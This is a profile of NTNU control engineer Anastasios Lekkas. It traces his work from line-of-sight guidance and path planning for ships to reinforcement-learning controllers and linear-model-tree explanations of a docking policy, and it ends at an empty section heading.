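# Anastasios M. Lekkas: from guidance of marine vehicles to explainable reinforcement learning at NTNU

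## Who is Anastasios Lekkas, and what posts has he held?

Anastasios M. Lekkas is a control engineer who works on vehicles that steer themselves, mostly ships and underwater craft. He is associate professor of autonomous systems at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim and director of SFI AutoShip, an autonomous-ship research centre hosted by NTNU. His early work dealt with the mathematics of making a vessel follow a path. Later, he and his students trained controllers to do such jobs by trial and error. It was hard to tell why those controllers acted as they did, and the group took up explainable AI, which develops methods for showing why a model gave a particular output.

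In April 2026, NTNU's *Faculty* page listed Lekkas as an associate professor in the Department of Engineering Cybernetics (the Norwegian name for what most universities call control engineering). In SFI AutoShip's *News & Events*, captions on photos from two gatherings in autumn 2024 identify him as centre director.

### From Patras to Trondheim, by way of Brussels

In 2008 Lekkas received a five-year diploma in mechanical and aeronautical engineering from the University of Patras in Greece, where he stayed for a year as a research associate in a laboratory for mechanical signals and automation. He moved to NTNU in August 2009 for a doctorate, which he finished in March 2014. These dates, and most of those that follow, come from his NTNU staff page, *Anastasios Lekkas*.

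He did his doctoral work at the cybernetics department and the Centre for Ships and Ocean Structures, a research centre at the same university. He worked mainly with Thor I. Fossen, a professor in the department. Fossen's name appears with his on the university's record of the thesis, *Guidance and Path-Planning Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, and on most of his papers from those years.

Engineers commonly divide the steering of an autonomous vehicle into three layers, two of which appear in the thesis title. Planning picks the route, such as a path from one quay to another that avoids the shallows. Guidance continually turns that path into heading and speed commands. Control then adjusts the rudder and propellers until the vessel reaches the commanded heading and speed. A fault in one layer passes down to the next, so even an excellent controller will hold a bad heading if guidance commands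 it.

After his doctorate, Lekkas spent ten months as a postdoctoral researcher at NTNU AMOS, a centre for autonomous marine operations. He then moved into research administration, working from February 2015 to December 2016 as a science officer in Brussels at the secretariat of JPI Oceans, through which European governments coordinate marine research. He also coordinated its network for calibrating marine sensors until May 2019. He returned to Trondheim in December 2016 and spent a year as a researcher in the Department of Marine Technology and two years as EU affairs manager at NTNU Oceans, the university's programme for ocean research. He continued to publish on path planning and guidance throughout. My guess is that his four years of administrative work counted in his favour when NTNU later needed someone to run a centre with more than twenty partner organisations.

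He became an associate professor in January 2018, a year before the EU job ended. On his staff page, he says one of his main goals is "to merge Artificial Intelligence (AI) methods with control engineering". He teaches mission planning for autonomous systems and advanced guidance, navigation and control.

Reinforcement learning soon became prominent among those AI methods. It trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The engineer defines what earns reward, for instance staying close to the path without moving the rudder too much, instead of writing the steering rule. A computer then makes many attempts, usually in simulation, and adjusts the controller towards whatever earned more reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps the state of the vehicle (its position, heading, speed and so on) to an action.

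### EXAIGON and the problem of the black box

In most modern work the policy is a neural network, the standard example of a black-box model. Anyone can record its inputs and outputs, but people can't get a usable reason for an output from the arithmetic in between. That may be tolerable in a game-playing program, but a ship's owner, insurer or regulator has better grounds to object.

EXAIGON, NTNU's project on this problem, ran from 2020 to 2024 with Lekkas as project manager and leader of one of its work packages. Its budget was 20 million kroner (about 2.2 million dollars), of which the Research Council of Norway, the state's research funder, provided 16 million. According to NTNU's *EXAIGON*, the project aimed to build up research and competence in explainable AI, covering both algorithm design and how people and machines behave together, so that AI systems could meet the standards of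 society and industry in "business-critical applications".

The project description lists three obstacles to trusting such systems. The first is opacity, meaning that people cannot see how the model reaches its output. The second is lack of robustness. On a ship, for example, a little sensor noise might cause a large and senseless change of course. The third is failure to generalise to situations unlike those the model was trained on, as when a controller trained in calm water meets a strong current.

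NTNU seems too generous in presenting explainable AI as a remedy for all three weaknesses, since an explanation directly addresses only opacity. It may also expose a weakness of the other two kinds, for example by showing that the distance to the quay has almost no effect on a docking policy's actions, but someone still has to repair the policy, so a fully explained controller can be fragile.

It also matters whether an explanation covers one decision or the whole model. Suppose an automatic ferry reverses its thrusters ten metres from the quay. The operator wants to know why it did that at that moment. An engineer deciding whether the ferry may carry passengers wants to know how the policy behaves over every approach it might have to make. An explanation of a single decision can satisfy the operator but be of almost no use to the engineer, while a description of the whole model may be too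 coarse to explain one odd manoeuvre.

NTNU's explainable AI group, which lists Lekkas among its researchers, distinguishes between ranking how much each input mattered for one data point and ranking this for the model as a whole. The group uses a bank loan to illustrate the kinds of explanation. An applicant could learn that low income was the main reason for the refusal. With a counterfactual explanation, the applicant would learn what would have had to be different for the bank to say yes, such as a smaller loan and a higher income.

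The group acknowledges that explanations can contradict one another and are sometimes wrong, and that researchers have no settled way of deciding when one represents the model well enough. A wrong explanation may be worse than none, since it leaves people confident in a false picture of the system. What people accept as an explanation is also partly a question for psychology. The computer scientist Tim Miller brought psychological research into the field with a 2019 article, *Explanation in artificial intelligence*, which drew on the social sciences. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites it.

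### Students and colleagues

Lekkas was the main supervisor of four doctoral students in the years around EXAIGON. Andreas Bell Martinsen started in 2018 on reinforcement learning for the guidance, navigation and control of marine vehicles. The finished thesis is titled *Optimization-based Planning and Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* in NTNU's list of people working on autonomous ships. The title does not mention learning, a small sign that the group kept using its older methods alongside the new ones. Martinsen's second supervisor was Sebastien Gros, now head of the department. Libo Xue, who also started in 2018, worked on AI planning and control for underwater intervention drones in the SEAVENTION project.

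The other two, Vilde Gjærum and Sindre Remman, belonged to EXAIGON and worked on explainable AI for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Gjærum started in 2019 and defended in 2023, and Remman's position ran from 2020 to 2024.

The staff page's list ends at about that point, but other records add more names. Lekkas and Morten Breivik supervised Simon Lexau's work on automatic docking. Lekkas also co-supervised Glenn Bitar and Emil Thyri, who both worked on autonomous ferries and had Breivik as main supervisor. He took on 29 master's students between 2017 and 2021. A later master's student, Hanna Waage Hjelmeland, wrote on adaptive stress testing of collision-avoidance systems. This technique searches a simulator for situations in which a system fails, which is another way to build trust in the system without having to explain its inner workings.

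Lekkas's most regular collaborator is Breivik, an associate professor in the same department and a former head of it. They have written papers together since 2013, on path generation, energy-saving routes for ferries, collision avoidance and docking. EXAIGON's key researchers included Associate Professor Inga Strümke, Helge Langseth and Eric Monteiro from the Department of Computer Science, and Adil Rasheed from Lekkas's department. The project therefore brought together people who build controllers and people who study machine learning itself.

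### SFI AutoShip

SFI is the Norwegian abbreviation for a centre for research-based innovation. The Research Council has funded these centres since 2005 so that companies and research groups can work together for longer than an ordinary project allows. Each centre runs for five years, with a possible extension of three, according to SFI AutoShip's *About* page. AutoShip started in December 2020 and was planned from the start to run for the full eight years, until late 2028.

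SFI AutoShip's budget is much larger than EXAIGON's. *Introducing SFI AutoShip* (Lundteigen, 2021) gives a figure of about 240 million kroner, including in-kind contributions such as partners' working time. The Research Council's share is 100 million kroner over the eight years, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *SFI Autoship* (2020). Mary Ann Lundteigen, a professor in the cybernetics department, was the centre's first director, and her plan included 21 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers.

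NTNU's cybernetics department hosts SFI AutoShip. The 23 original partners included NTNU, SINTEF, the Institute for Energy Technology, the University of Oslo (for maritime law), the Norwegian Maritime Authority, the Coastal Administration, the equipment maker Kongsberg, the classification society DNV, the insurer Gard and several ship operators. Fugro and Reach Subsea, which survey and service installations at sea, were not partners in 2020 but appear in the centre's *Partners* list. Lundteigen explained why the group was so mixed in Ocean Autonomy's *SFI Autoship*, an article from the centre's early days. She said that insurers have to understand the risk because nobody will send goods or passengers on an uninsured vessel, and that the rules of traffic at sea have to develop at the same time as the technology.

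The centre's stated aim is autonomous sea transport that is safe, secure, sustainable and affordable. In the same article, Breivik defined this aim more precisely using the car industry's scale of autonomy, which runs from zero to five. At level three, the vehicle handles most tasks, but a person must step in when something goes wrong. At level four, it handles everything within one defined operation, and a person can still override it. Level five needs no human attention under any conditions. AutoShip aimed to solve level-four problems, with full autonomy for a few selected uses. Breivik expected several level-four vessels within five to ten years.

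Research at the centre covers five areas: autonomy and control, digital infrastructure, remote operation and human factors, safety and assurance, and sustainable operations. Four test cases from industry connect this research to real vessels, covering deep-sea bulk shipping, short-sea container traffic, ferries and offshore support.

Lekkas first led the autonomy package, AutoRemote. According to NTNU's *AutoRemote*, its objective is to develop the perception and decision-making systems that an autonomous ship needs to complete its mission, with fallbacks for extraordinary events. Half of the package combines data from radar, cameras and other instruments into a picture of the ship's surroundings. The other half uses that picture for automatic control, with a long-term interest in autonomous decision-making that draws on both optimal control and AI and is supported by dependable low-level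 controllers. One of its doctoral projects, Joel Jose's, concerns a collision-avoidance system designed to be explainable from the start. Lekkas moved up to succeed Lundteigen in August 2022. Edmund Førland Brekke now leads the package, according to SFI AutoShip's *Contact* page.

As director, he hosts the centre's events. In September 2024 he welcomed 60 people from research and industry to a workshop. In October more than 100 people came to the annual meeting, where he and Are Jørgensen of DNV took questions on stage. The meeting also covered DNV's new classification rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships, and included a demonstration of NTNU's two small experimental ferries, milliAmpere 1 and 2, crossing a canal in Trondheim under remote and automatic control.

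He has continued his research while running a centre for autonomous ships. The centre's publication list, NTNU's *2024*, includes a survey of automated docking and a study of docking a large container ship in wind and current, both with Lexau and Breivik. It also includes a paper on mission planning with Miguel Hinostroza, a researcher in the department, and one on landing a drone on a boat. The container ship study used a nonlinear PID controller, a variant of the feedback method that industry has relied on for decades, so he evidently does not use learned controllers for every job.

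Ole Andreas Alsos, a professor of interaction design who heads NTNU's Shore Control Lab, leads AutoShip's human-factors package. He and Lekkas both led packages at the centre before Lekkas became its director. Alsos's package studies the people who will watch over autonomous ships from land, and NTNU's *ROC & Human Factors* page lists doctoral projects there on explainable AI and on making a ship's automated decisions transparent to its operators.

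### What he has said in public

A few searches for interviews and news coverage, one of them in Norwegian, found nothing in which Lekkas gives his views on autonomous ships, human oversight, catastrophic risk from AI or AI regulation. He may well have spoken about some of these topics. He was on the programme for a session on autonomous ships at NTNU's Ocean Week in May 2023 and took part in a webinar on docking the same year, but the centre shares its webinar recordings only with its partners.

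His colleagues have said more, but their views should not be taken as his. Lundteigen told Ocean Autonomy that ships may never reach level five, and questioned whether the investment would be sustainable. The Autoteaming project, in which Alsos and Brekke take part, starts from the position that advanced automation should, in NTNU's words, "support navigators, not replace them". It is due to end with a demonstration of passenger ferries with no navigator on board and a person supervising from shore.

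## How did his work move from designed steering rules to learned controllers?

Lekkas's doctoral work centres on line-of-sight (LOS) guidance, a rule that aims a vehicle at a point on the path a set distance ahead. Marine engineers adapted it from missile guidance, and it was already one of their most popular methods when Lekkas (2014) set out to improve it in *Guidance and Path-Planning Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*.

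### Line-of-sight guidance

The computer first finds the point on the path nearest to the vessel. The distance to that point is the cross-track error, y, which is positive when the vessel lies to the right of the path. From there the computer measures a lookahead distance, Δ, forward in the path's direction and steers for the point it reaches. The desired course is

desired course = γ + arctan(−y/Δ)

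where γ is the direction of the path itself.

Suppose the path runs due north and the vessel is 20 metres to the right of it. With a lookahead of 40 metres, the vessel steers about 27 degrees to the left of north. With a lookahead of 100 metres, it steers only about 11 degrees to the left. At a speed of 5 metres per second, it closes on the path at about 2.2 metres per second with the shorter lookahead and about 1 metre per second with the longer one.

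A short lookahead looks better on those figures, but a ship takes time to turn, and one that arrives at a steep angle will cross the line, correct, and may well cross it again. A long lookahead avoids this swinging but makes the approach slower. Engineers often settle for about two ship lengths.

Lekkas and Fossen instead let the lookahead depend on the error:

Δ = Δmin + (Δmax − Δmin) · e^(−Ky²)

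Far from the path, the exponential term vanishes and Δ falls to its minimum, so the vessel steers more directly back towards it. Close to the path, Δ rises towards its maximum and the vessel approaches more gradually. The constant K sets how quickly Δ changes with distance from the path. For example, with limits of 40 and 100 metres and K = 0.0025, the lookahead at 20 metres from the path is about 62 metres and the correction is about 18 degrees. Other researchers had already varied Δ by solving an optimisation problem during the voyage. This formula needs far less computing power, which matters on a small underwater vehicle.

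Lekkas tested the idea on a simulated Mariner-class cargo ship 161 metres long. He first tried a range of fixed lookaheads and found that 300 metres gave the smallest total squared error at 7 metres per second. He then compared that fixed value with the varying rule, using limits of 200 and 1,000 metres. The fixed rule reached the line sooner but oscillated around it before settling, while the varying rule arrived a little later without overshooting. He gives no total squared error for the varying rule, so this test supports it only for its smoother approach. The varying rule also needs a suitable K, since a bad value keeps Δ near its minimum almost everywhere.

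### Currents, and what the proofs assume

Under the plain rule, a steady sideways current keeps a ship off its path whatever the value of Δ. Suppose a ship moves through the water at 5 metres per second and a current pushes it sideways at half a metre per second. To stay on the line, the ship must point about 6 degrees into the current. But the rule corrects the heading only when the ship is off the line, so the ship drifts until the error is large enough to produce those 6 degrees. It then travels parallel to the path, 4 metres off with a lookahead of 40 metres and 10 metres off with one of 100. The varying rule does little better, because its lookahead is longest close to the path. With the limits and K used above, the ship would settle about 9 metres off. On a curved path the error never settles, because the angle between the current and the path keeps changing.

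A vessel that can measure its movement over the ground can subtract its sideslip, the angle between where it points and where it goes. Underwater vehicles often lack that measurement. Other researchers had already addressed this with integral LOS guidance, which adds up the cross-track error over time and feeds the sum into the steering command. The sum keeps growing until the vessel points far enough into the current to eliminate the error. Lekkas and Fossen derived their own integral law, and then two adaptive versions that use speed through the water to estimate the current's sideways effect and correct for it while the vessel is under way. All these changes stay inside the guidance layer, so the autopilot needs no redesign. The theory covers steady disturbances but not gusts.

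Lekkas uses Lyapunov's method to prove that LOS guidance brings a vessel to its path. The method is to find a quantity that measures distance from the goal and show that it always decreases. Here the quantity is half the squared cross-track error, which changes at the rate −Uy²/√(Δ² + y²), where U is the vessel's speed. This rate is negative whenever a moving vessel is off the path. The basic proof assumes calm conditions, a known sideslip angle and a vessel that turns to each commanded heading instantly. It also assumes that the speed stays above a fixed minimum, because a vessel that gradually slowed to a halt might never reach the path.

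No ship can do that, so Lekkas also analyses the guidance and the autopilot together. He proves that the combination still converges for one autopilot, designed using a simplified model of how a ship responds to its rudder. He acknowledges that a real rudder often behaves less regularly and that the model's coefficients change with speed. The proof also leaves out the limit on rudder angle, although the simulated Mariner had one. The proof addresses convergence, while his evidence of how well the rules perform comes from simulations.

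### Corners on Fermat's spiral

Lekkas also worked on the shape of the path itself. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Dubins showed that the shortest route for a forward-moving vehicle with a minimum turning radius consists of straight lines and circular arcs. A straight line has zero curvature and an arc of radius R has curvature 1/R, so the required sideways acceleration, which is speed squared times curvature, jumps where they meet. For a ship entering an arc of 100-metre radius at 5 metres per second, it jumps from zero to 0.25 metres per second squared. The ship can't change its acceleration instantly, so it slides off the path.

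With Breivik, Fossen and Andreas Dahl, a master's student he helped supervise, Lekkas replaced the arc with pieces of Fermat's spiral, r = k√θ. Here r is the distance from the spiral's centre, θ the angle swept and k a scale factor. The curvature is zero at the centre and rises smoothly from there, so a spiral whose centre sits at the end of the straight joins it without a jump in curvature. A mirrored piece then brings the curvature smoothly back to zero where the turn meets the next straight.

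Road and path designers already had a curve with this property, the clothoid, but finding points on it means evaluating integrals numerically. Points on Fermat's spiral have the coordinates k√θ cos θ and k√θ sin θ. To fit the spiral to a corner, the computer finds the θ at which θ + arctan(2θ) equals half the required turn, which takes a single step of a standard numerical method at ordinary precision. It then sets k so that the vessel can follow the curve at its tightest point.

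The smoother turn needs more room. At a right-angled corner, a ship with a 100-metre turning radius starts turning about 150 metres before the corner with these formulas, compared with 100 metres for a circular arc. It also passes 48 metres from the corner instead of 41, which could be dangerous if the planner had placed the corner to avoid a rock. Lekkas, Mauro Candeloro and others therefore developed a method that draws candidate routes midway between obstacles, rejects those without enough clearance, and then smooths the corners.

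### Learning to steer in simulation

*End-to-end training for path following and control of marine vehicles* (2018), an NTNU master's thesis, points out that methods like these usually take considerable expertise to apply. Its alternative was deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network with several layers. Martinsen and Lekkas published two papers on this approach the same year. *Straight-Path Following for Underactuated Marine Vessels using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) dealt with straight lines in an unknown current, using a simulated Mariner. *Curved Path Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extended the approach to curves and added a container ship and a slow, heavy tanker.

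Both papers use deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), an algorithm that trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow if the ship takes a given action in a given state. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts the critic to fit the rewards received, then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated reward.

In the curved-path work, the policy receives nine numbers: the cross-track error and its rate of change, the ship's course and heading relative to the path and their rates of change, and the ship's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. It gets no measurement of the current, but the difference between course and heading gives the sideslip, which plain LOS guidance does not account for. The policy outputs a rudder angle, so one network serves as both guidance system and autopilot.

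The reward for staying near the path follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres. It is 1 on the path, about 0.6 at 10 metres and almost 0 at 30 metres. Martinsen and Lekkas subtract a penalty for moving the rudder quickly, which stops the policy from swinging it rapidly from side to side. They give no path reward when the ship points more than 90 degrees away from the path's direction, because otherwise the policy could gain reward by going backwards.

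Training ran in simulated episodes of 1,000 seconds, each from a random position near the path. Starting with straight lines and moving on to curves saved time. When straight lines made up 30 per cent of the training data, training took 40 to 50 per cent less time than with curves alone, for similar performance. Martinsen and Lekkas then compared the policies with LOS guidance on a curved path, adding up the bell-curve reward over each run:

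| Simulated ship | Current | LOS guidance | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariner | none | 161 | 3,264 |
| Mariner | 0.9 m/s | 499 | 3,134 |
| Container ship | none | 807 | 2,430 |
| Container ship | 0.9 m/s | 829 | 2,763 |
| Tanker | none | 65 | 1,010 |
| Tanker | 0.9 m/s | 62 | 819 |

The learned policy scores higher every time, by a factor of between 3 and 20, but that doesn't make it 20 times as accurate. The reward is almost zero beyond 30 metres from the path, so a ship that held a steady line 40 metres away would score next to nothing. The policy had also been trained to maximise this score, while LOS guidance was not designed to do so.

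The LOS results are also odd. A current should make plain LOS guidance worse, yet its score for the Mariner tripled when the simulation included one. Martinsen and Lekkas acknowledge that LOS results vary with tuning, and the improvement claimed in the master's thesis is only over LOS guidance "in its basic form". A fairer comparison would have been with one of the integral or adaptive versions in Lekkas's own thesis. The 2018 work does show that a network can learn to steer three very different simulated ships without being given their equations of motion, but this is a narrower result than the table suggests.

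### Putting the vessel model back

Martinsen and Lekkas, now joined by Gros, next brought some of those equations back. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Tracking Control of USVs in Varying Operational Conditions*, Martinsen, Lekkas and colleagues (2020) assumed that the general form of a ship's equations and the ship's inertia are known. Their controller estimates the remaining 19 parameters during operation, including two for environmental forces. It uses this model to compute the thrust that should keep the vessel on its planned trajectory. A policy learned by an actor-critic method corrects the remaining error. This policy is much simpler than the 2018 networks. It starts from a conventional optimal controller, and the algorithm keeps its parameters close to that starting point.

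This time there were sea trials, using *ReVolt*, a 1:20 scale model of a concept ship from DNV GL (now DNV), 3 metres long and weighing 257 kilograms. It moved around a five-metre square, with separate tests of forward, sideways and turning motion, and then followed a straight-segment path and a curved one. It completed all three tasks, though less accurately than its detailed simulation, or digital twin. Martinsen and colleagues attributed most of the difference to noisy measurements, especially of velocity at low speed. The thrusters also took time to turn and spin up, and their software did not account for a recently fitted stabilising fin. The trials show that the method works on water, but not that it works better than older ones, because they compared the boat only with its digital twin.

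The theory behind it also has a gap. The tracking error stays within bounds under what Martinsen and colleagues call "a number of strict assumptions", but that result applies to a policy with no limit on its output, whereas the policy on *ReVolt* had a limit because real thrusters do. They also say that nobody yet knows how to verify a controller that keeps changing its own parameters at sea.

Martinsen, Lekkas and Gros then moved to model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the vessel to plan the best sequence of thruster commands for a short period ahead, carries out the first, and then plans again from fresh measurements. In *Reinforcement learning-based NMPC for tracking control of ASVs* (2022), they used reinforcement learning to tune such a controller while it ran. They tested it in simulation and at sea on NTNU's passenger ferry milliAmpere, and reported better tracking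 and lower energy use than other state-of-the-art methods. Lekkas and Gros also co-authored *Reinforcement Learning based on Scenario-tree MPC for ASVs* (2021), which applied a similar combination to avoiding obstacles and coping with thruster failures.

Other researchers have continued along the same lines. Shen, Xu and Miao (2026), in *Research on robot path tracking method based on IDDPG-MPC*, use an improved form of DDPG to choose heading changes and MPC to control the thrust and rudder. Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, ran field tests of a purely learned controller for collecting floating waste, with uneven drag and an off-centre load. They still considered robustness to such disturbances insufficiently explored.

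### What a learned policy gives up

The LOS rule fits on one line and has a single setting, Δ, so an engineer can work out what changing it from 40 metres to 100 will do. The actor network in the curved-path work, with layers of 400 and 300 units, has about 125,000 parameters. The LOS rule also comes with a proof, and when conditions at sea break one of its assumptions, the engineer knows which one. A neural policy has no such proof by default. It may be possible to supply one later for a restricted kind of policy, and the *ReVolt* work attempted roughly that.

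In return, the neural policy can be designed without an accurate vessel model, though this advantage is limited. The 2018 policies were not given the ships' equations, but they trained in a simulator built from them, so errors in the simulator may affect the steering. Plain LOS guidance doesn't need a model of the ship's dynamics either; Lekkas's work used one for the autopilot. Learning has a clearer advantage where nobody can write down a good rule, and following a path in open water isn't an obvious example.

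Lekkas seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, because he kept working with explicit models. In 2018, the same year as the learning papers, he published a paper with Glenn Bitar and Breivik on energy-saving routes for ferries. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019), a study of deep reinforcement learning, cites it. He also worked with Bitar, Breivik and Bjørn-Olav Eriksen on collision avoidance that follows the traffic rules at sea. With Martinsen and Gros, he treated docking as an optimal-control problem, in which the computer searches for the best manoeuvre within the limits of the thrusters and the space in the harbour. He, Lexau and Breivik later surveyed automated docking as part of the same line of work, which continued while others in his group were training a neural network to dock a ship.

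## How did his group explain a neural network that docks a ship?

The docking network came from Ella-Lovise Rørvik's 2020 master's thesis at NTNU. Rørvik trained it to bring a simulated ship to its berth in Trondheim harbour from up to 400 metres away. Between 2021 and 2023, Lekkas, Vilde Gjærum and others in EXAIGON used the network to test explanation methods.

The case for machine learning is stronger in docking than in path following. A ship near a quay has almost no room for error, and wind and current affect a slow ship more than a fast one. These effects are hard to model, and most conventional controllers depend on an accurate model.

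### The docking policy

The simulated ship has two swiveling thrusters at the stern and one in the bow that pushes sideways. The policy issues five commands: a force for each stern thruster (from −70 to 100 kilonewtons), an angle for each (up to 90 degrees either way) and a force for the bow thruster (up to 50 kilonewtons either way). It receives nine inputs. Three give the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, three give its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and two give the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle. The ninth records whether the ship has hit something. It matters only in training, where a collision brings a large penalty and ends the run.

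The network has two layers of 400 units between its inputs and its commands, with about 166,000 parameters. Rørvik trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages large changes to the policy after any one batch of experience. Training took about 6 million interactions with the simulator. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) describe how Rørvik built up the task in stages, starting with a ship that only had to hold its position. At first the ship kept away from its berth, because it was penalised for approaching obstacles and the quay is an obstacle. Rørvik fixed this with a reward for closing the distance to the berth.

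The policy is for calm weather and a harbour without traffic. It does not account for the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea or any speed limit in the harbour. The simulator also applies no external forces to the ship, although disturbances help make docking hard.

In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022, first presented in 2021), Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas argue that the opacity of such networks severely limits their use on real vessels, for reasons of cost, safety and assurance (the evidence that a system is fit for use). They want an explanation of the whole policy or, at a minimum, of each action.

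### A tree that imitates the network

The group leaves the network in control and runs a simpler surrogate model beside it. The surrogate is a linear model tree (LMT), a decision tree that divides the inputs into regions and fits linear functions in each. Each branch tests one input, for instance whether the ship is moving forward faster than half a metre per second. The results lead to a leaf, which holds one linear function for each of the five commands.

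To grow the tree, a computer starts with a large set of recorded states and the network's command in each. It tries splitting this set in two at various values of every input, fits linear functions to both sides of each split, and keeps the split with the smallest squared error. It then picks another region to divide and repeats the process until the tree reaches its maximum number of leaves or no worthwhile split remains. Because the limit is on leaves, not depth, the tree can have many small regions near the quay, where the manoeuvres are intricate, and a few large ones in open water. The computer never undoes a split, so it can miss a good one that would have followed a poor one. Gjærum and her co-authors added some randomness to the search to reduce this problem.

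Once the tree exists, feature attribution takes very little arithmetic. In each linear function, an input x has a weight w, so it contributes w·x to the command. Its share of the credit is

I = w·x / Σ|w·x|

where the sum runs over all the inputs. Suppose only two inputs affect the bow thruster in a certain leaf, with the distance to the quay contributing 2 and the turning rate −1. The absolute values add up to 3, so the shares are 2/3 and −1/3. The distance pushed the command up, and the turning rate pushed it down half as hard.

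Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out the path through the tree. A ship may be in a particular leaf only because it is close to an obstacle, yet the formula may assign the obstacle no importance if the leaf's function gives it a small weight. The formula also leaves out the constant term, so it gives no explanation for a leaf that always outputs the same command.

Another weakness is that an input with the value zero gets no credit, however much it matters. This may have affected the result for a ship that had reached its berth, where the tree gave most of the credit to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Gjærum and colleagues regard this as correct, since those inputs and the turning rate were changing while the ship's position was almost constant. But the position relative to the berth is close to zero once the ship arrives, so the formula would probably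 give it little credit even if it mattered.

The first tree had 681 leaves, and the deepest was 15 questions down. The main difficulty was getting balanced data. The group let the tree steer the simulated ship, collected more examples from the runs that failed, and built a new tree. They repeated this ten times. In 1,000 test runs, the chosen tree's average error for each command was between 7.6 and 9.3 per cent of that command's range. For one of the stern thrusters, the error was about 16 kilonewtons in force and 17 degrees in angle. When the tree steered the ship by itself, it failed about 3 per cent more often than the network.

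The two models behaved similarly in most of the runs where only the tree failed, and Gjærum and colleagues conclude that the explanations are still useful there. The models differed most in runs where the network itself failed, which is a problem because an investigator most wants an explanation after a collision. The difference may come from too little data, unusually complicated behaviour, or a starting position so bad that the network never found a good strategy for it. Gjærum and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the two models disagree. This is practical, since both would be running anyway, but they did not test it.

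### A smaller tree and two displays

Gjærum and Lekkas, with Strümke and Ole Andreas Alsos, then changed the order in which the computer looks for cuts. It first tries the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then the nearest obstacle, and finally the ship's speeds. They chose this order to match how a guidance system works. This order also puts similar situations close together in the tree, which makes it easier to find the part that applies.

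They recorded the network docking from 1,000 starting points, using 800 to build the trees, 50 to choose between them and 150 for the final test. Errors are averages, as a share of each command's range:

| Tree | Leaves | Error across the five commands |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | 681 | 7.6–9.3% |
| New data, no set order | 467 | 3.8–7.8% |
| New data, position first | 312 | 1.3–2.2% |
| New data, position first | 100 | 1.8–2.7% |

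The first tree was tested on different runs, so the fairest comparison is with the 467-leaf tree. The new order produced a smaller tree than that one, with less than half the errors. It also cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 seconds to 118.

An average error of 2 per cent can still include some large errors. For one stern thruster, the 312-leaf tree was off by 3.6 kilonewtons on average, but the standard deviation was 7.8, which suggests many small errors and a few large ones. The tree's commands sometimes jump as the ship crosses from one region to another, and so do the explanations. Some of the measured error is harmless, however, because a thruster's angle makes no difference when its force is zero, and different combinations of thrusters can move the ship in the same way. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total force and turning moment, and found that the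 two models behaved very similarly, though not identically.

It is less clear how well the new trees can dock the ship. The network docked it from two difficult starting points, but the paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which trees did. Gjærum and colleagues say that the network performs better than the trees. They point out that if a tree could match the network, the ship could use the tree alone, and the attributions would then certainly describe the controller.

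By my count, a tree with 312 leaves and five functions per leaf has about 14,000 coefficients. That is a twelfth of the network's parameters, but still far too many for a person to take in. The authors say that all their trees are too large to read as a whole, so only accuracy should decide between them. That seems a little hasty, because the 100-leaf tree is only about half a percentage point less accurate, and an engineer might accept that for a tree a third of the size.

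The same paper proposes separate displays for developers and seafarers. Developers work in a simulator with plenty of time and nothing at stake, so their display plots every input, command and attribution over the whole run, with shading to mark the gap between network and tree. Seafarers may have seconds to decide whether to take over, while watching several other instruments. Their display shows the thrusters' action on a drawing of the ship and combines the attributions into four bars, for distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading.

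The software calculates those bars by adding up the absolute values of the shares across all five commands. The seafarer can therefore see that velocity mattered a lot, but not whether it pushed a command up or down. The authors also warn that someone could mistake a tall velocity bar for high speed. They did not test either display on its intended users, so the choice of four bars is still a reasonable guess about what helps on a ship's bridge.

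### Trees compared with SHAP and LIME

Two better-known methods can also produce attributions for a docking network. LIME generates many slightly altered versions of the state to be explained and fits a simple model to the network's outputs for them. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide an outcome among its contributors. Jakob Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas applied LIME, a version of SHAP called Kernel SHAP, and linear model trees to a docking policy in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021). The group later cited this comparison as evidence that methods that fit a new model for every explanation are often too slow for live use.

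Timings from another field suggest that this objection is much stronger against SHAP than against LIME. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports run times on business data, using a server with 80 processor cores. A SHAP explanation took about 30 seconds on average, and about 90 seconds for some of the more accurate models. LIME took about a tenth of a second. The times would differ for a docking network, but someone deciding whether to stop a ship could use an explanation that arrives in a tenth of a second, not one that takes half a minute.

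The group also objects that changing one input at a time can produce states that never occur, such as a ship that has moved ten metres towards the quay without getting any closer to it. The explanation then depends partly on how the network responds to impossible states. A tree built from recorded runs mostly avoids this but has a related problem. In a single harbour, the ship's position largely determines its distance from the nearest obstacle, so a linear function can shift weight from one of these inputs to the other and still fit the data almost equally well. Two trees with the same error could then yield different explanations of the same command.

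In 2023, Gjærum, Strümke, Løver, Lekkas and Tim Miller published a further comparison of ways to build model trees. They found that a single tree should produce all the commands, because separate trees miss how commands depend on one another, as the force and angle of a single thruster do. They also found again that arranging the inputs by engineering knowledge gave more accurate trees in less time. Gjærum (2023) included the study in a doctoral thesis and wrote there that the explanations are valid only to the extent that the tree resembles the network.

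### Asking what the network would have done

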